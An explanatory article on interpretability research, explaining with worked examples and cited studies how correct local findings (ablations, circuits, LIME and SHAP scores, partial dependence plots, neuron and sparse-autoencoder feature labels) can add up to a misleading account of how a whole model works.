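# Locally correct explanations that mislead about how a whole model works

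## What does it mean for an explanation to be right in its parts and wrong about the whole?

Interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the many numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody writes an explanation of what those numbers do, so researchers study the network piece by piece. They name a pattern of internal activity that accompanies a topic, isolate a few components that seem to do one job, or score how much each word of a prompt influenced one answer. Research on the internal computation, rather than on inputs and outputs alone, is called *mechanistic interpretability*.

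Researchers can test each of these findings separately, and many pass. But when people combine them to explain how the model works, the explanation can be wrong even if every finding is correct. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of this work. They give the hypothetical case of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and truthfully reports that it found no circuit for deception, though there may be one in the other 70%.

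### How a transformer computes

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list, called the *residual stream*, passes through the network from the first layer to the last, and each layer adds to it.

A layer has two kinds of part. *Attention heads* move information between positions in the text, so that the last word of a sentence can receive something from a name near the beginning. *MLP blocks* (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on one position at a time: they multiply the list by a matrix, pass each result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiply again. Both kinds of part add their output to the stream, so at any depth

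*stream = starting numbers + everything the attention heads have written + everything the MLP blocks have written*

This sum is a large part of why people explain transformers piece by piece, since it has one term per component. But the terms depend on one another. Each component reads a stream that earlier ones have changed, so removing an early attention head also changes the later terms. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to experiments in which later components partly made up for a missing head, by amounts that varied from input to input. The sum therefore shows what each component wrote on one run, but not what would happen if that component were removed.

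### The pieces and the tests

A *feature* is a pattern in a model's internal activity that researchers take to stand for one thing. This activity consists of numbers, and the pattern is usually a direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Suppose activity along some direction rises whenever the text mentions the colour blue. A person or a language model reads the passages where this happens and writes a short description, "the colour blue", which is called the *feature label*.

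Many features come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to express the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A *transcoder* is similar, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace a step of computation. A *cross-layer transcoder* also predicts the outputs of all later layers. A *replacement model* is the original model with some of its parts swapped for transcoders or other simpler substitutes.

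A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly carries out a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a small circuit in a two-layer model with no MLP blocks, where two heads are enough to continue the sequence A B C A B with C. One head writes each token's identity into the next position, so the position of C carries a trace of the B before it. The other head, working at the final B, uses that trace to locate C and copy it. Much of the later research uses a harder test task, *indirect object identification* (IOI), where the model must complete "Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers often compare two circuits by their *overlap*, the number of edges they share divided by the total number of distinct edges across both. Two circuits of ten edges each with five in common have an overlap of 5/15, or one third.

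An *attribution* is a score for how much an input or an internal part of a model contributed to a particular output. If a medical model predicts flu, "sneeze" and "headache" might get positive scores and "no fatigue" a negative one.

*Ablation* removes a part's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average, or its value on another input. A researcher might set one head's output to zero and check whether "Mary" is still the model's top prediction. *Patching* copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving the output of one MLP block, and pasting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that block has something to do with which landmark the sentence is about.

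Researchers use both operations to test whether a circuit is *sufficient*, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour alone, and whether it is *necessary*, meaning that removing it destroys the behaviour. A circuit can have either property without the other.

### Local and global, behavioural and mechanistic

A local explanation covers one input, one component or one dataset, while a global explanation covers the whole model. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) illustrates the difference with a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of yes-or-no questions. A person can read a small tree in full, which gives them a global explanation. A large tree is too much to take in, but a person can still follow the questions along a single path from root to leaf. Each path accurately explains the prediction at its end but doesn't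 describe the tree's other branches.

The standard statement of the problem comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, a method that explains one prediction of any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words, and records the classifier's answer on each. It then fits a weighted sum to those answers, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily, and presents the sum's weights as the explanation. Because the fit is only meant to be good near one input, Ribeiro and colleagues warned that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity". A word that matters a great deal across the model may not matter for this input, and vice versa. They added that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but that finding a globally faithful explanation simple enough to read was still a challenge for complex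 models.

There are also two kinds of faithfulness. *Behavioural faithfulness* is how closely an explanation's outputs match the model's outputs on a set of inputs. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is whether the explanation reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms. Two programs can sort every list identically using different steps, so checking the sorted lists won't reveal which program produced them. The problem is worse for neural networks because nobody can check every input, so a substitute that takes different steps may match the model on every tested input and differ from it on others.

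People confuse these two distinctions. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats "global" and "mechanistic" as near-synonyms. But much mechanistic work is local, so looking inside the model does not by itself make an explanation global. Barez and colleagues separate circuits that researchers trace for a single prompt from circuits for a whole task, and in practice even a task means a particular dataset.

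### A two-input example

The function max(*a*, *b*) outputs the larger of its two inputs. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Changing only *a* to 0 leaves the output at 1, so *a* is not needed here. Changing only *b* to 0 also leaves the output at 1, so *b* is not needed here either. Both findings are true, but the conclusion that neither input matters is false, because the output drops to 0 when both inputs are 0.

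The claims "*a* is not needed" and "*b* is not needed" were each true only while the other input stayed at 1. The mistake is to combine them without those conditions, because together they then describe a function that ignores its inputs.

Running the test the other way gives a different answer. Start from *a* = *b* = 0 and raise either input to 1, and the output goes all the way to 1. By that test each input is sufficient, while by the removal test neither is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about circuits. Where either of two components is enough, spoiling one at a time finds nothing, and restoring one at a time finds both. Where the model needs both components together, it is the other way round. (Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order of adding the inputs, would give *a* and *b* half the credit each.)

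The same failure can occur in a neural network. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows a small network that behaves the same way at the same point. Its gradient, the output's sensitivity to a tiny nudge, is also zero there, so a gradient-based score gives neither input any importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a smooth example with a single input. The function 1 − e^(−5*x*) rises by about 0.993 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at *x* = 1 is only about 0.034. A score based on the slope alone makes the input look nearly irrelevant, although it produced almost the whole output.

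Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research systematically misses causes that have equally good backups, because most causal methods change something and look for a difference, and changing such a cause makes none. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, some heads in a language model become active only when researchers knock out the heads that normally supply the name. These backups tend to be partial, though. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% visible to an experimenter. Removing one part at a time may therefore understate that part's importance without hiding it completely.

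### Three ways true pieces mislead

*The parts hold only on the inputs tested.* Dasgupta and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels a photograph "savannah", with the explanation that the photograph contains a zebra. Anyone who accepts that explanation will expect other photographs with zebras to get the same label. To test this expectation, they measure the probability that the classifier gives the same label to another input that the explanation fits. The result depends on where the inputs come from. If an explanation of an animal recogniser leaves out marsupials, it may be fine in North America and poor in Australia, even though neither the recogniser nor the explanation has changed.

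Patching has the same limit. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that its results apply only to the prompts used in the experiment. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Success on those tasks is weak evidence that the explanations hold elsewhere, though it is not evidence that they fail.

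*The pieces leave out parts or interactions.* Suppose a researcher patches between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". The experiment will find components that deal with which politician it is, but it will miss whatever makes the answer a country, because that part does the same thing in both runs. Mueller found a similar omission in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit was correct about what affected the answer, including a feature for "next item in a sequence". But it showed no inputs to that feature, because the original search kept only parts that affected the final answer. Mueller repeated the search with that feature as the target and found a chain leading to it, from features for particular numbers, to features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing lists.

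Local explanations can also hide interactions between words. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran LIME on a neural network that classified the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. The explanation gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although only their combination was responsible for the prediction. Those weights are locally accurate, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from them that the network generally treats "bad" as praise.

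An explanation can be right that each step depends on the one before it, yet wrong to imply that the last step depends on the first. In an example Mueller borrows from a philosopher, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Mueller expects most chains of dependence in neural networks to fail in this way, except where all the information has to pass through one bottleneck. Mueller infers this from how networks are wired and did not measure how often it happens.

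An explanation can fit the evidence and still be wrong because a rival account fits it equally well. Component A may affect the output through B, or it may affect the output directly while B only boosts the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives identical results in both cases. Only path patching, which changes what one component sends to one other, tells them apart. It is also possible to confuse information that is present in a model with information the model uses. Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers could read linguistic properties off a model's activity even though its task did not require them, so showing that a model represents something does not show that it relies on it.

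### What counts as a documented case

A four-line example using max(*a*, *b*) is enough to show that the pieces of an explanation *could* mislead. A documented case needs pieces that passed some test of their own, a claim about the whole that someone drew from them or naturally would, and a check on that claim that does not simply reuse the evidence for the pieces.

Hu and colleagues retell a clear example from neuroscience. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, they disrupt its song at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had also disrupted the circuits downstream. The first result is still correct, but the second experiment overturns the conclusion people would naturally draw from it, that the region produces the song.

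Researchers can best check an explanation of a neural network when they already know how the network works, either because they built it by hand or because it computes something very simple (Olah used a network that computes absolute values). If there are few possible inputs, they can test the explanation on all of them. Otherwise, they can test it on new kinds of input, or disturb several components at once and compare the result with its prediction.

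Disagreement between two explanations is weaker evidence. If two circuits for one behaviour share few edges, one of them may be wrong, or the model may have two routes to the same answer and each circuit may correctly describe one. A proof that a method can mislead is also weaker evidence when the question is how often it does. The strongest checks work best on small systems. Nobody has a known correct explanation of a large language model to check others against, so the best-documented failures will tend to come from networks that least resemble the ones people use, and counting them does not give a failure rate.

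## Can correct explanations of single predictions add up to a wrong account of the model?

Correct explanations of single predictions can add up to a wrong account of the model, even when the model has only two inputs. LIME and SHAP, the best-known tools for explaining single predictions, give each input a number. These numbers can mislead when someone collects many of them and reads them as a description of the whole model.

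### How LIME and SHAP score an input

LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's answers on altered copies of one input. In symbols, Ribeiro and colleagues look for the simple model *h* that minimises

*Σ π(z) · (f(z) − h(z))² + Ω(h)*

Here *f* is the model to be explained, and the sum runs over the altered copies *z*. The term Ω(*h*) penalises complexity, for instance by ruling out any explanation that uses more than ten words. The weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows. The user of LIME chooses σ, and so decides how large the "local" region is.

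SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows its rule from game theory. Imagine revealing the inputs one at a time and watching the expected prediction move. An input's score is the average change when its turn comes, over every possible order. For a model with *d* inputs, input *i* gets

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

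The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the inputs in *S* keep their actual values and the rest take values from the data. The scores always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

"Values from the data" is ambiguous. The software can draw values for the missing inputs without regard to the known ones, or draw only values that occur alongside the known ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two methods agree in general only when the inputs are independent. Most software uses the first method, which is easier but involves running the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur.

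### Two functions with the same importance chart

Take two inputs, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and two models: *f* = *x*₁·*x*₂ and *g* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2.

In *f*, knowing *x*₁ alone doesn't help you predict the output, because *x*₂ is as likely to flip the sign as to keep it. So *x*₁ contributes 0 when it comes first and *x*₁·*x*₂ when it comes second, for an average of *x*₁·*x*₂/2. *x*₂ gets the same value. In *g*, the inputs don't interact, and each gets half its own value.

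| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | *f* | Scores for *f* | *g* | Scores for *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

At (1, 1) the models give the same prediction with the same explanation. At (1, −1) they differ, with *x*₁ lowering the output of *f* and raising the output of *g*. Yet every score in the table is either 0.5 or −0.5, so the mean absolute score is 0.5 for both inputs in both models. A chart of global importance, which usually plots that mean, would show the same two equal bars for *f* and *g*.

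The scores are all correct, but the chart doesn't show that *x*₁ has no fixed effect in *f*. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) warns that additive scores combine interaction effects with the effects of individual inputs, which can leave users thinking that the model weighs each input independently.

The full table does show the difference between the models. In *g* the score of *x*₁ always has the same sign as *x*₁, while in *f* it can have either sign. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that interactions can appear in the pattern across many explanations even though no single explanation separates them out. It also proposes SHAP interaction values, which split the credit into main effects and effects of pairs. For *f* the pair gets all the credit, and for *g* the main effects do. This makes each explanation longer, since one of the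 paper's medical datasets has 79 inputs and therefore 3,081 pairs. Pairs also can't isolate an effect that needs three inputs at once.

### What the average leaves out

A model can also depend heavily on an input for a few people and hardly at all for the rest. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. They ranked its inputs by mean absolute SHAP score, as the SHAP software does. Capital gain ranked third, but it was among the three most important inputs for only 20% of the people in the data. Hours worked per week had a much lower mean score (0.43, against 0.73 for capital gain) but was in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean score, but some extreme cases put it second by the range of its scores.

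Anyone who reads the usual chart as a list of what the model considers for a typical person would therefore misjudge the role of capital gain. A different summary would fix that mistake but might cause another. The range, for example, can increase sharply because of a single unusual record.

Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten developers who used interpretability tools. All ten relied on averaged rankings somewhere in their work, although some knew the drawbacks. In a second study, seven of them saw the usual ranking first and then three alternatives beside it. They became less sure that they understood the model, and one was no longer certain which ranking to trust. This doubt may be healthy, but the interviews did not test whether the developers had become more accurate.

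Discarding an input can be unsafe even if its SHAP score is zero on every data point. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example in which the data lie on a ring in the plane. The output changes with the first input even where the second stays fixed, yet the first input scores zero everywhere on the ring. SHAP mixes coordinates from different data points, so it also evaluates the model off the ring, where the researchers chose the function's values to cancel the score.

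They fix this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so the average also covers those unreal combinations. They proved that a small average then means the input has little effect. The fix wouldn't distinguish *f* from *g*, though, because their inputs are already independent and shuffling them changes nothing.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an optimisation program to find their function, and their result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one like it. They list ten scientific papers, on subjects from drinking water to dementia, that use averaged SHAP scores as a measure of global importance. Most of these papers focus on the top-ranked inputs, and the scientists are careful about discarding the others.

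### Credit for inputs that played no part

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) disputes even the assumption made so far, that each score is a fair account of its own prediction. One of its test models has six inputs, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The model outputs *x*₁ + *x*₂ when *x*₆ is zero or below, and *x*₃ + *x*₄ otherwise.

Suppose *x*₆ is negative. Changing *x*₃ then has no effect on the prediction, but SHAP still gives it a score, because in half of the orders *x*₃ comes before *x*₆, when the sign of *x*₆ is not yet known. The score for *x*₃ is a quarter of its value, and the score for *x*₁ is three quarters of its value. So if *x*₁ = 0.2 and *x*₃ = 0.8, *x*₁, which the model used, gets 0.15, while *x*₃, which had no effect, gets 0.20.

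Amoukou and Brunel describe such inputs as not influencing the output, which is true of the prediction being explained but not of the model, since *x*₃ matters whenever the switch is on. An input that the model never uses gets a Shapley score of exactly zero. A defender of SHAP could reply that the scores explain how a prediction departs from the average, and that *x*₃ does affect what one would expect before seeing *x*₆. But someone who takes *x*₃ for a reason behind their own result will change it and find that nothing happens. *VARSHAP* (2025) also traces the problem to filling in missing inputs from the whole dataset, and raises the concern that different factors may matter for some patients than for the general population.

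Amoukou and Brunel ran SHAP and LIME on three artificial models, 50 times each, and measured what share of the active inputs each method ranked highest. The share was 41%, 30% and 44% for SHAP, and 53%, 43% and 44% for LIME. It was 50% every time for a purely global ranking, which ignores the individual case.

The first SHAP figure looks too low. Applied exactly to the switch model, the SHAP formula would rank the active inputs highest about 80% of the time, so the way the experiment estimated or ranked the scores may have made SHAP look worse than it is. LIME's accuracy also depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on small text classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, and it recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered. Those classifiers included decision trees, so LIME can work on models with some branching.

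Amoukou and Brunel propose a remedy that falls between local and global explanation. For each data point, their method measures how much the prediction error grows without each input. It then groups points with similar results and gives every point its group's average. On the three artificial models, it found 97%, 86% and 67% of the active inputs. If a group lies wholly inside one region of the model, such as the cases where *x*₆ is negative, inputs that are active only in other regions can't distort the group's scores.

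But the grouping has to find those regions, and Amoukou and Brunel show that it fails on a function that multiplies *x*₂ by the sign of *x*₁. When each input is −1 or 1, this function equals *x*₁·*x*₂. Their method squares the errors, so it cannot separate the cases where *x*₁ preserves the sign of *x*₂ from those where *x*₁ flips it. Adding the unsquared errors to the comparison separates them.

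### A plot that someone has made look neutral

Another common summary, the *partial dependence plot*, doesn't use the scores. It shows how a model's average prediction changes with one input. To get the point for age 20, an analyst sets every customer's age to 20, leaves the other inputs unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for each age gives a curve.

The curve distinguishes the two earlier functions because it slopes upwards for *g* and is flat for *f*. But the flat curve is also misleading, since a reader could easily conclude from it that the model ignores *x*₁. In fact, every change in *x*₁ flips the output of *f*, and the rises and falls cancel in the average.

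Huang and Hooker, writing for the Wharton School's online journal, describe how a company could produce a flat curve on purpose. With Xin, they studied the kind of models insurers use to set prices, in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Interpretability* (2025). Setting every customer's age to 20 creates people who cannot exist, such as a 20-year-old with decades of driving experience. The model's predictions for these impossible customers count towards the curve but affect nobody's premium. The researchers changed a model's predictions in regions of the data with almost no real customers until its plot for driver age looked neutral, while its predictions for real policyholders stayed largely the same.

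Unlike the other cases, such as the census model and *x*₁·*x*₂, the insurance example involves deliberate manipulation. It shows what a dishonest company could get past a regulator who checks only the plot, but it is little evidence of how often honest plots mislead. It exploits the same weakness as the ring example, which is that the method queries the model about cases outside the data. Huang and Hooker recommend comparing the model's actual outputs for real groups of customers, such as age bands, to avoid using invented cases.

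### What people conclude from local explanations

A misleading summary does harm only if people believe it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether people overrate what local explanations from SHAP have taught them about a model. They were looking for the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Psychologists have found that people tend to think they understand objects such as a bicycle or a crossbow until someone asks them to explain how they work.

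The study had 40 participants in moderated video sessions and 107 online. Most participants had little practical knowledge of AI. They played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests at a time. Each request showed a predicted risk of default, with colours indicating how far each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered it. The model was a random forest, a vote among 100 decision trees, and used only seven facts. Participants could load more requests or invent their own. They first rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. They then wrote down how they thought it worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results, rating their understanding again after each step.

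By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group had lowered their rating. The average fell from 4.60 to 3.73 in the moderated group and from 4.75 to 3.64 in the online group. Out of eight questions, the moderated group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Participants had learned something about the model, but much less than they thought.

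It is harder to say how much of the overconfidence came from the explanations. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing predictions without explanations, and the explanations raised that by only 0.42. Everyone had seen explanations before taking the test, so we can't tell from the study whether SHAP helped or hurt. The online group spent under four minutes on average exploring the explanations. They mostly kept their ratings until they saw their scores, and seeing those scores might lower anyone's rating of their own understanding.

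Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments bear more directly on how people generalize from single predictions to the whole model. All six noticed that the facts about a borrower interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some inferred incomplete rules, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another fact, such as gender, also mattered. Several said it was hard to know when an unusual case revealed a general rule.

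### Did local methods ever promise a global view?

The obvious defence against these complaints is that averaging the scores and drawing the wrong conclusion is a misuse of the method, not a flaw in its mathematics. Lundberg and Lee defined a SHAP score as an input's importance "for a particular prediction", and Ribeiro and colleagues warned from the start that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity.

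This argument successfully defends the formulas but misdescribes the tools, because their makers also offered them for global use. The LIME paper proposes explaining several representative predictions to give "a global understanding" of a model. Lundberg and colleagues present local explanations as building blocks for the same purpose, and the SHAP software draws the averaged chart itself. *φ-Table* (2025) reports that ranking by score size is still the common format for global SHAP explanations.

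A handful of local explanations can sometimes lead people to a correct conclusion about a whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

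Snow is an easy case, however, because it pushed the classifier the same way in every photograph. LIME's procedure for choosing which predictions to show selects a set that covers the important inputs, but it doesn't check whether an input's effect changes between predictions. On *x*₁·*x*₂, the single explanation at (1, 1) gives weight to both inputs and so already counts as full coverage. The procedure therefore doesn't favor (1, −1) as the next example, although that example would show a reader that the model isn't an average.

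## How far can a feature label be trusted beyond the examples it was written from?

A feature label such as "the colour blue" usually fits the few dozen passages its author read. People then treat it as a rule and expect the feature to activate on every mention of blue and on nothing else. Many such rules turn out to be wrong when researchers test them on new text.

### How researchers write and score labels

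A large sparse autoencoder can have a million features, so language models now write most of the labels. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains how these descriptions were scored. GPT-4 wrote a description of what activated a neuron, then used it to guess how strongly the neuron would activate on ten passages. Five of these contained the neuron's strongest activations, and five were random. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the true values.

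A score like this can miss large errors. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron activates only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. All five top passages contain "2000", so the error can show up only if at least one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of that is about 0.5% (1 − 0.999⁵).

Newer scoring methods need less compute and are somewhat broader. In *detection*, a language model reads the label and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it gets passages with some words marked and judges whether those words activate the feature. Researchers also no longer rely only on the strongest activations. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took five examples from each quarter of a feature's activation range. But the non-activating passages are still random, which makes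 the test easy. A language model can tell a passage about blue paint from one about tax law without any information on whether the feature also activates on "turquoise".

Strong activations also can't show what lowers a neuron's activation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, describe neurons in image classifiers that respond to the absence of something. A neuron for Irish setters might be activated by a setter's features and inhibited by the snouts of other breeds. The images that activate it most contain no such snouts, so a label written from them would leave the snouts out. Hesse and colleagues recommend also looking at the inputs that produce a neuron's lowest activations.

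### A neuron with a new meaning in each dataset

This problem is older than automatic labelling. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model from 2018, by listing the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described a character pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list would support a confident label, but the three labels would be unrelated.

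Neuron 221 was not unusual, since neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four datasets. Pairs of annotators looked for a pattern in lists of ten sentences, without knowing which lists were random. Both annotators found one in 80% of the lists from neurons and in 14% of the lists of random sentences, so the patterns were mostly real. But they also found patterns in 82% of the lists from randomly chosen directions, about the same rate as for neurons. A pattern in a direction's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the direction means anything in particular.

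Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences, with similar sentences close together and each dataset in its own region. The sentences farthest along any direction in one dataset therefore belong to a cluster of similar sentences, but in another dataset they belong to a different cluster. A few directions did keep a meaning across datasets. For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and words they checked, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation increased in all four datasets, far more than expected by chance. In any single dataset the figure was between 23% and 30%, so most of these trends did not hold across all four.

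### Testing the best-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the GPT-4 labels, all from the top 0.6% by score. For each label, a language model listed words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. On average, the neuron activated on 64% of them. The researchers also collected text that activated the neuron, and only 50% of it fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

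This test is harder than the labels were meant to pass. Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, while a high GPT-4 score only meant that the label covered most of the neuron's behaviour at its strongest activations. Some of the failure therefore comes from readers treating a description of the strongest activations as a description of all of them.

The labels did worse on causal tests. For example, a test might run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but set the neurons labelled "years" to the values they have on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. In tests of this kind, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random neurons, except when the labels were about numbers. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept had much more effect, but it still took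 hundreds of them.

These results may suggest that single neurons are the wrong thing to label, since a network can spread one concept over many of them. Sparse autoencoders are meant to fix that by finding better directions, but they also introduce their own error.

### "Starts with S", except for "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that track the first letter of a word. First letters make a good test because the right answer is known for every word. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, feature 6510 appears to track words that start with S. It activates on most of them but not on "short", even though the model can still identify that word's first letter.

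The cause is that training a sparse autoencoder balances accurate reconstruction of the model's activity against a penalty on feature activity. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. In the readable solution, each direction has its own feature, and both features activate on "short", for a total strength of 2. But "short" always starts with S, so the "short" feature can instead point halfway between the two directions and rebuild the activity exactly on its own, at strength √2 (about 1.41). The "starts with S" feature then has to stay off, or the S would count twice. Both solutions are equally accurate, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it.

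Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption* and reproduced it with four made-up features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the more general feature stopped activating on examples that contained both.

They then checked that the same thing had happened in the real model. Feature 1085 activates on "short", "SHORT" and similar forms. Its direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as feature 6510's does, but on "short" it activates about five times as strongly as 6510 usually does, so it adds about as much of the S direction. Removing 1085 damaged the model's answer about the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. Removing everything in 1085 except its S component had no significant effect.

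The label "starts with S" fits the examples that activate feature 6510, but it doesn't hold as a general rule. The label "short" is also incomplete, because it leaves out the S. Nobody could have found either problem from the examples that activate 6510, since "short" isn't among them.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They probably undercounted it, because their measure only includes cases where a single feature takes over completely. They measured it only for first letters, but there is good reason to expect it wherever one concept always implies another, as "algebra" implies "maths", because the same explanation applies. Absorption would matter most to someone using a "harmful request" feature to detect such requests, because they could miss the ones that have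 a more specific feature of their own.

### How many labels fail?

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for gaps like this without choosing a concept in advance. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activate it. The test doesn't use a label, so a badly written label can't make a good feature look unreliable.

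They tested 2,061 features from a million-feature dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, and 1,347 of these had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of those 1,347, 82 (6%) activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (just under 2%) on no more than a fifth. The new passages did not seem to be the cause. Annotators compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, and rated 79% of the passages indistinguishable from the examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

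On this evidence, most well-scored features respond reliably to text that closely resembles their examples. But Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and discarded almost four fifths of them because they were too rare or did not activate reliably on short excerpts. Failures to respond may well be more common among the discarded features. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. Absorption would produce such a trend, since a larger dictionary has room for more specific features.

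Kim and colleagues report much worse results, partly because they did not start from features that already scored well. Three language models wrote labels for all 16,384 features in a dictionary for Gemma-2-9b, and three experts sorted the features by whether the labels matched the examples.

| Verdict | Share of features, across the three experts |
|---|---|
| Labels fit the examples | 45–51% |
| Examples have no coherent pattern | 43–46% |
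| Labels miss a pattern that is there | 5–9% |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | under 1% |

If this is right, bad labels result mostly from bad features, and rewriting the labels won't help much. The percentages are rough, and the study supports nothing more precise than "about half". Each expert gave a final verdict by hand on only 85 to 106 features, and a classifier extended those verdicts to the rest. One of the researchers, with help from a language model, later made a reference set from the 233 features that the experts had judged by hand. The experts' own verdicts scored between 0.60 and 0.65 against this set (1 would be perfect agreement), and the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The set contains many hard cases, so the classifier may be more accurate overall than its scores suggest.

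Automatic scores alone are not a reliable way to identify incoherent features. A rule that used only these scores and default thresholds put 58% of the incoherent features in the reference set in the "well explained" category.

The experts only compared features whose directions were similar, which may explain why the last row of the table seems to conflict with the finding that absorption is widespread. A search like this would probably have missed feature 1085, which overlaps only slightly with the "starts with S" direction. One expert did find a clear case. A feature for words beginning with "sta" seemed to skip "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked fine until the expert read the two side by side.

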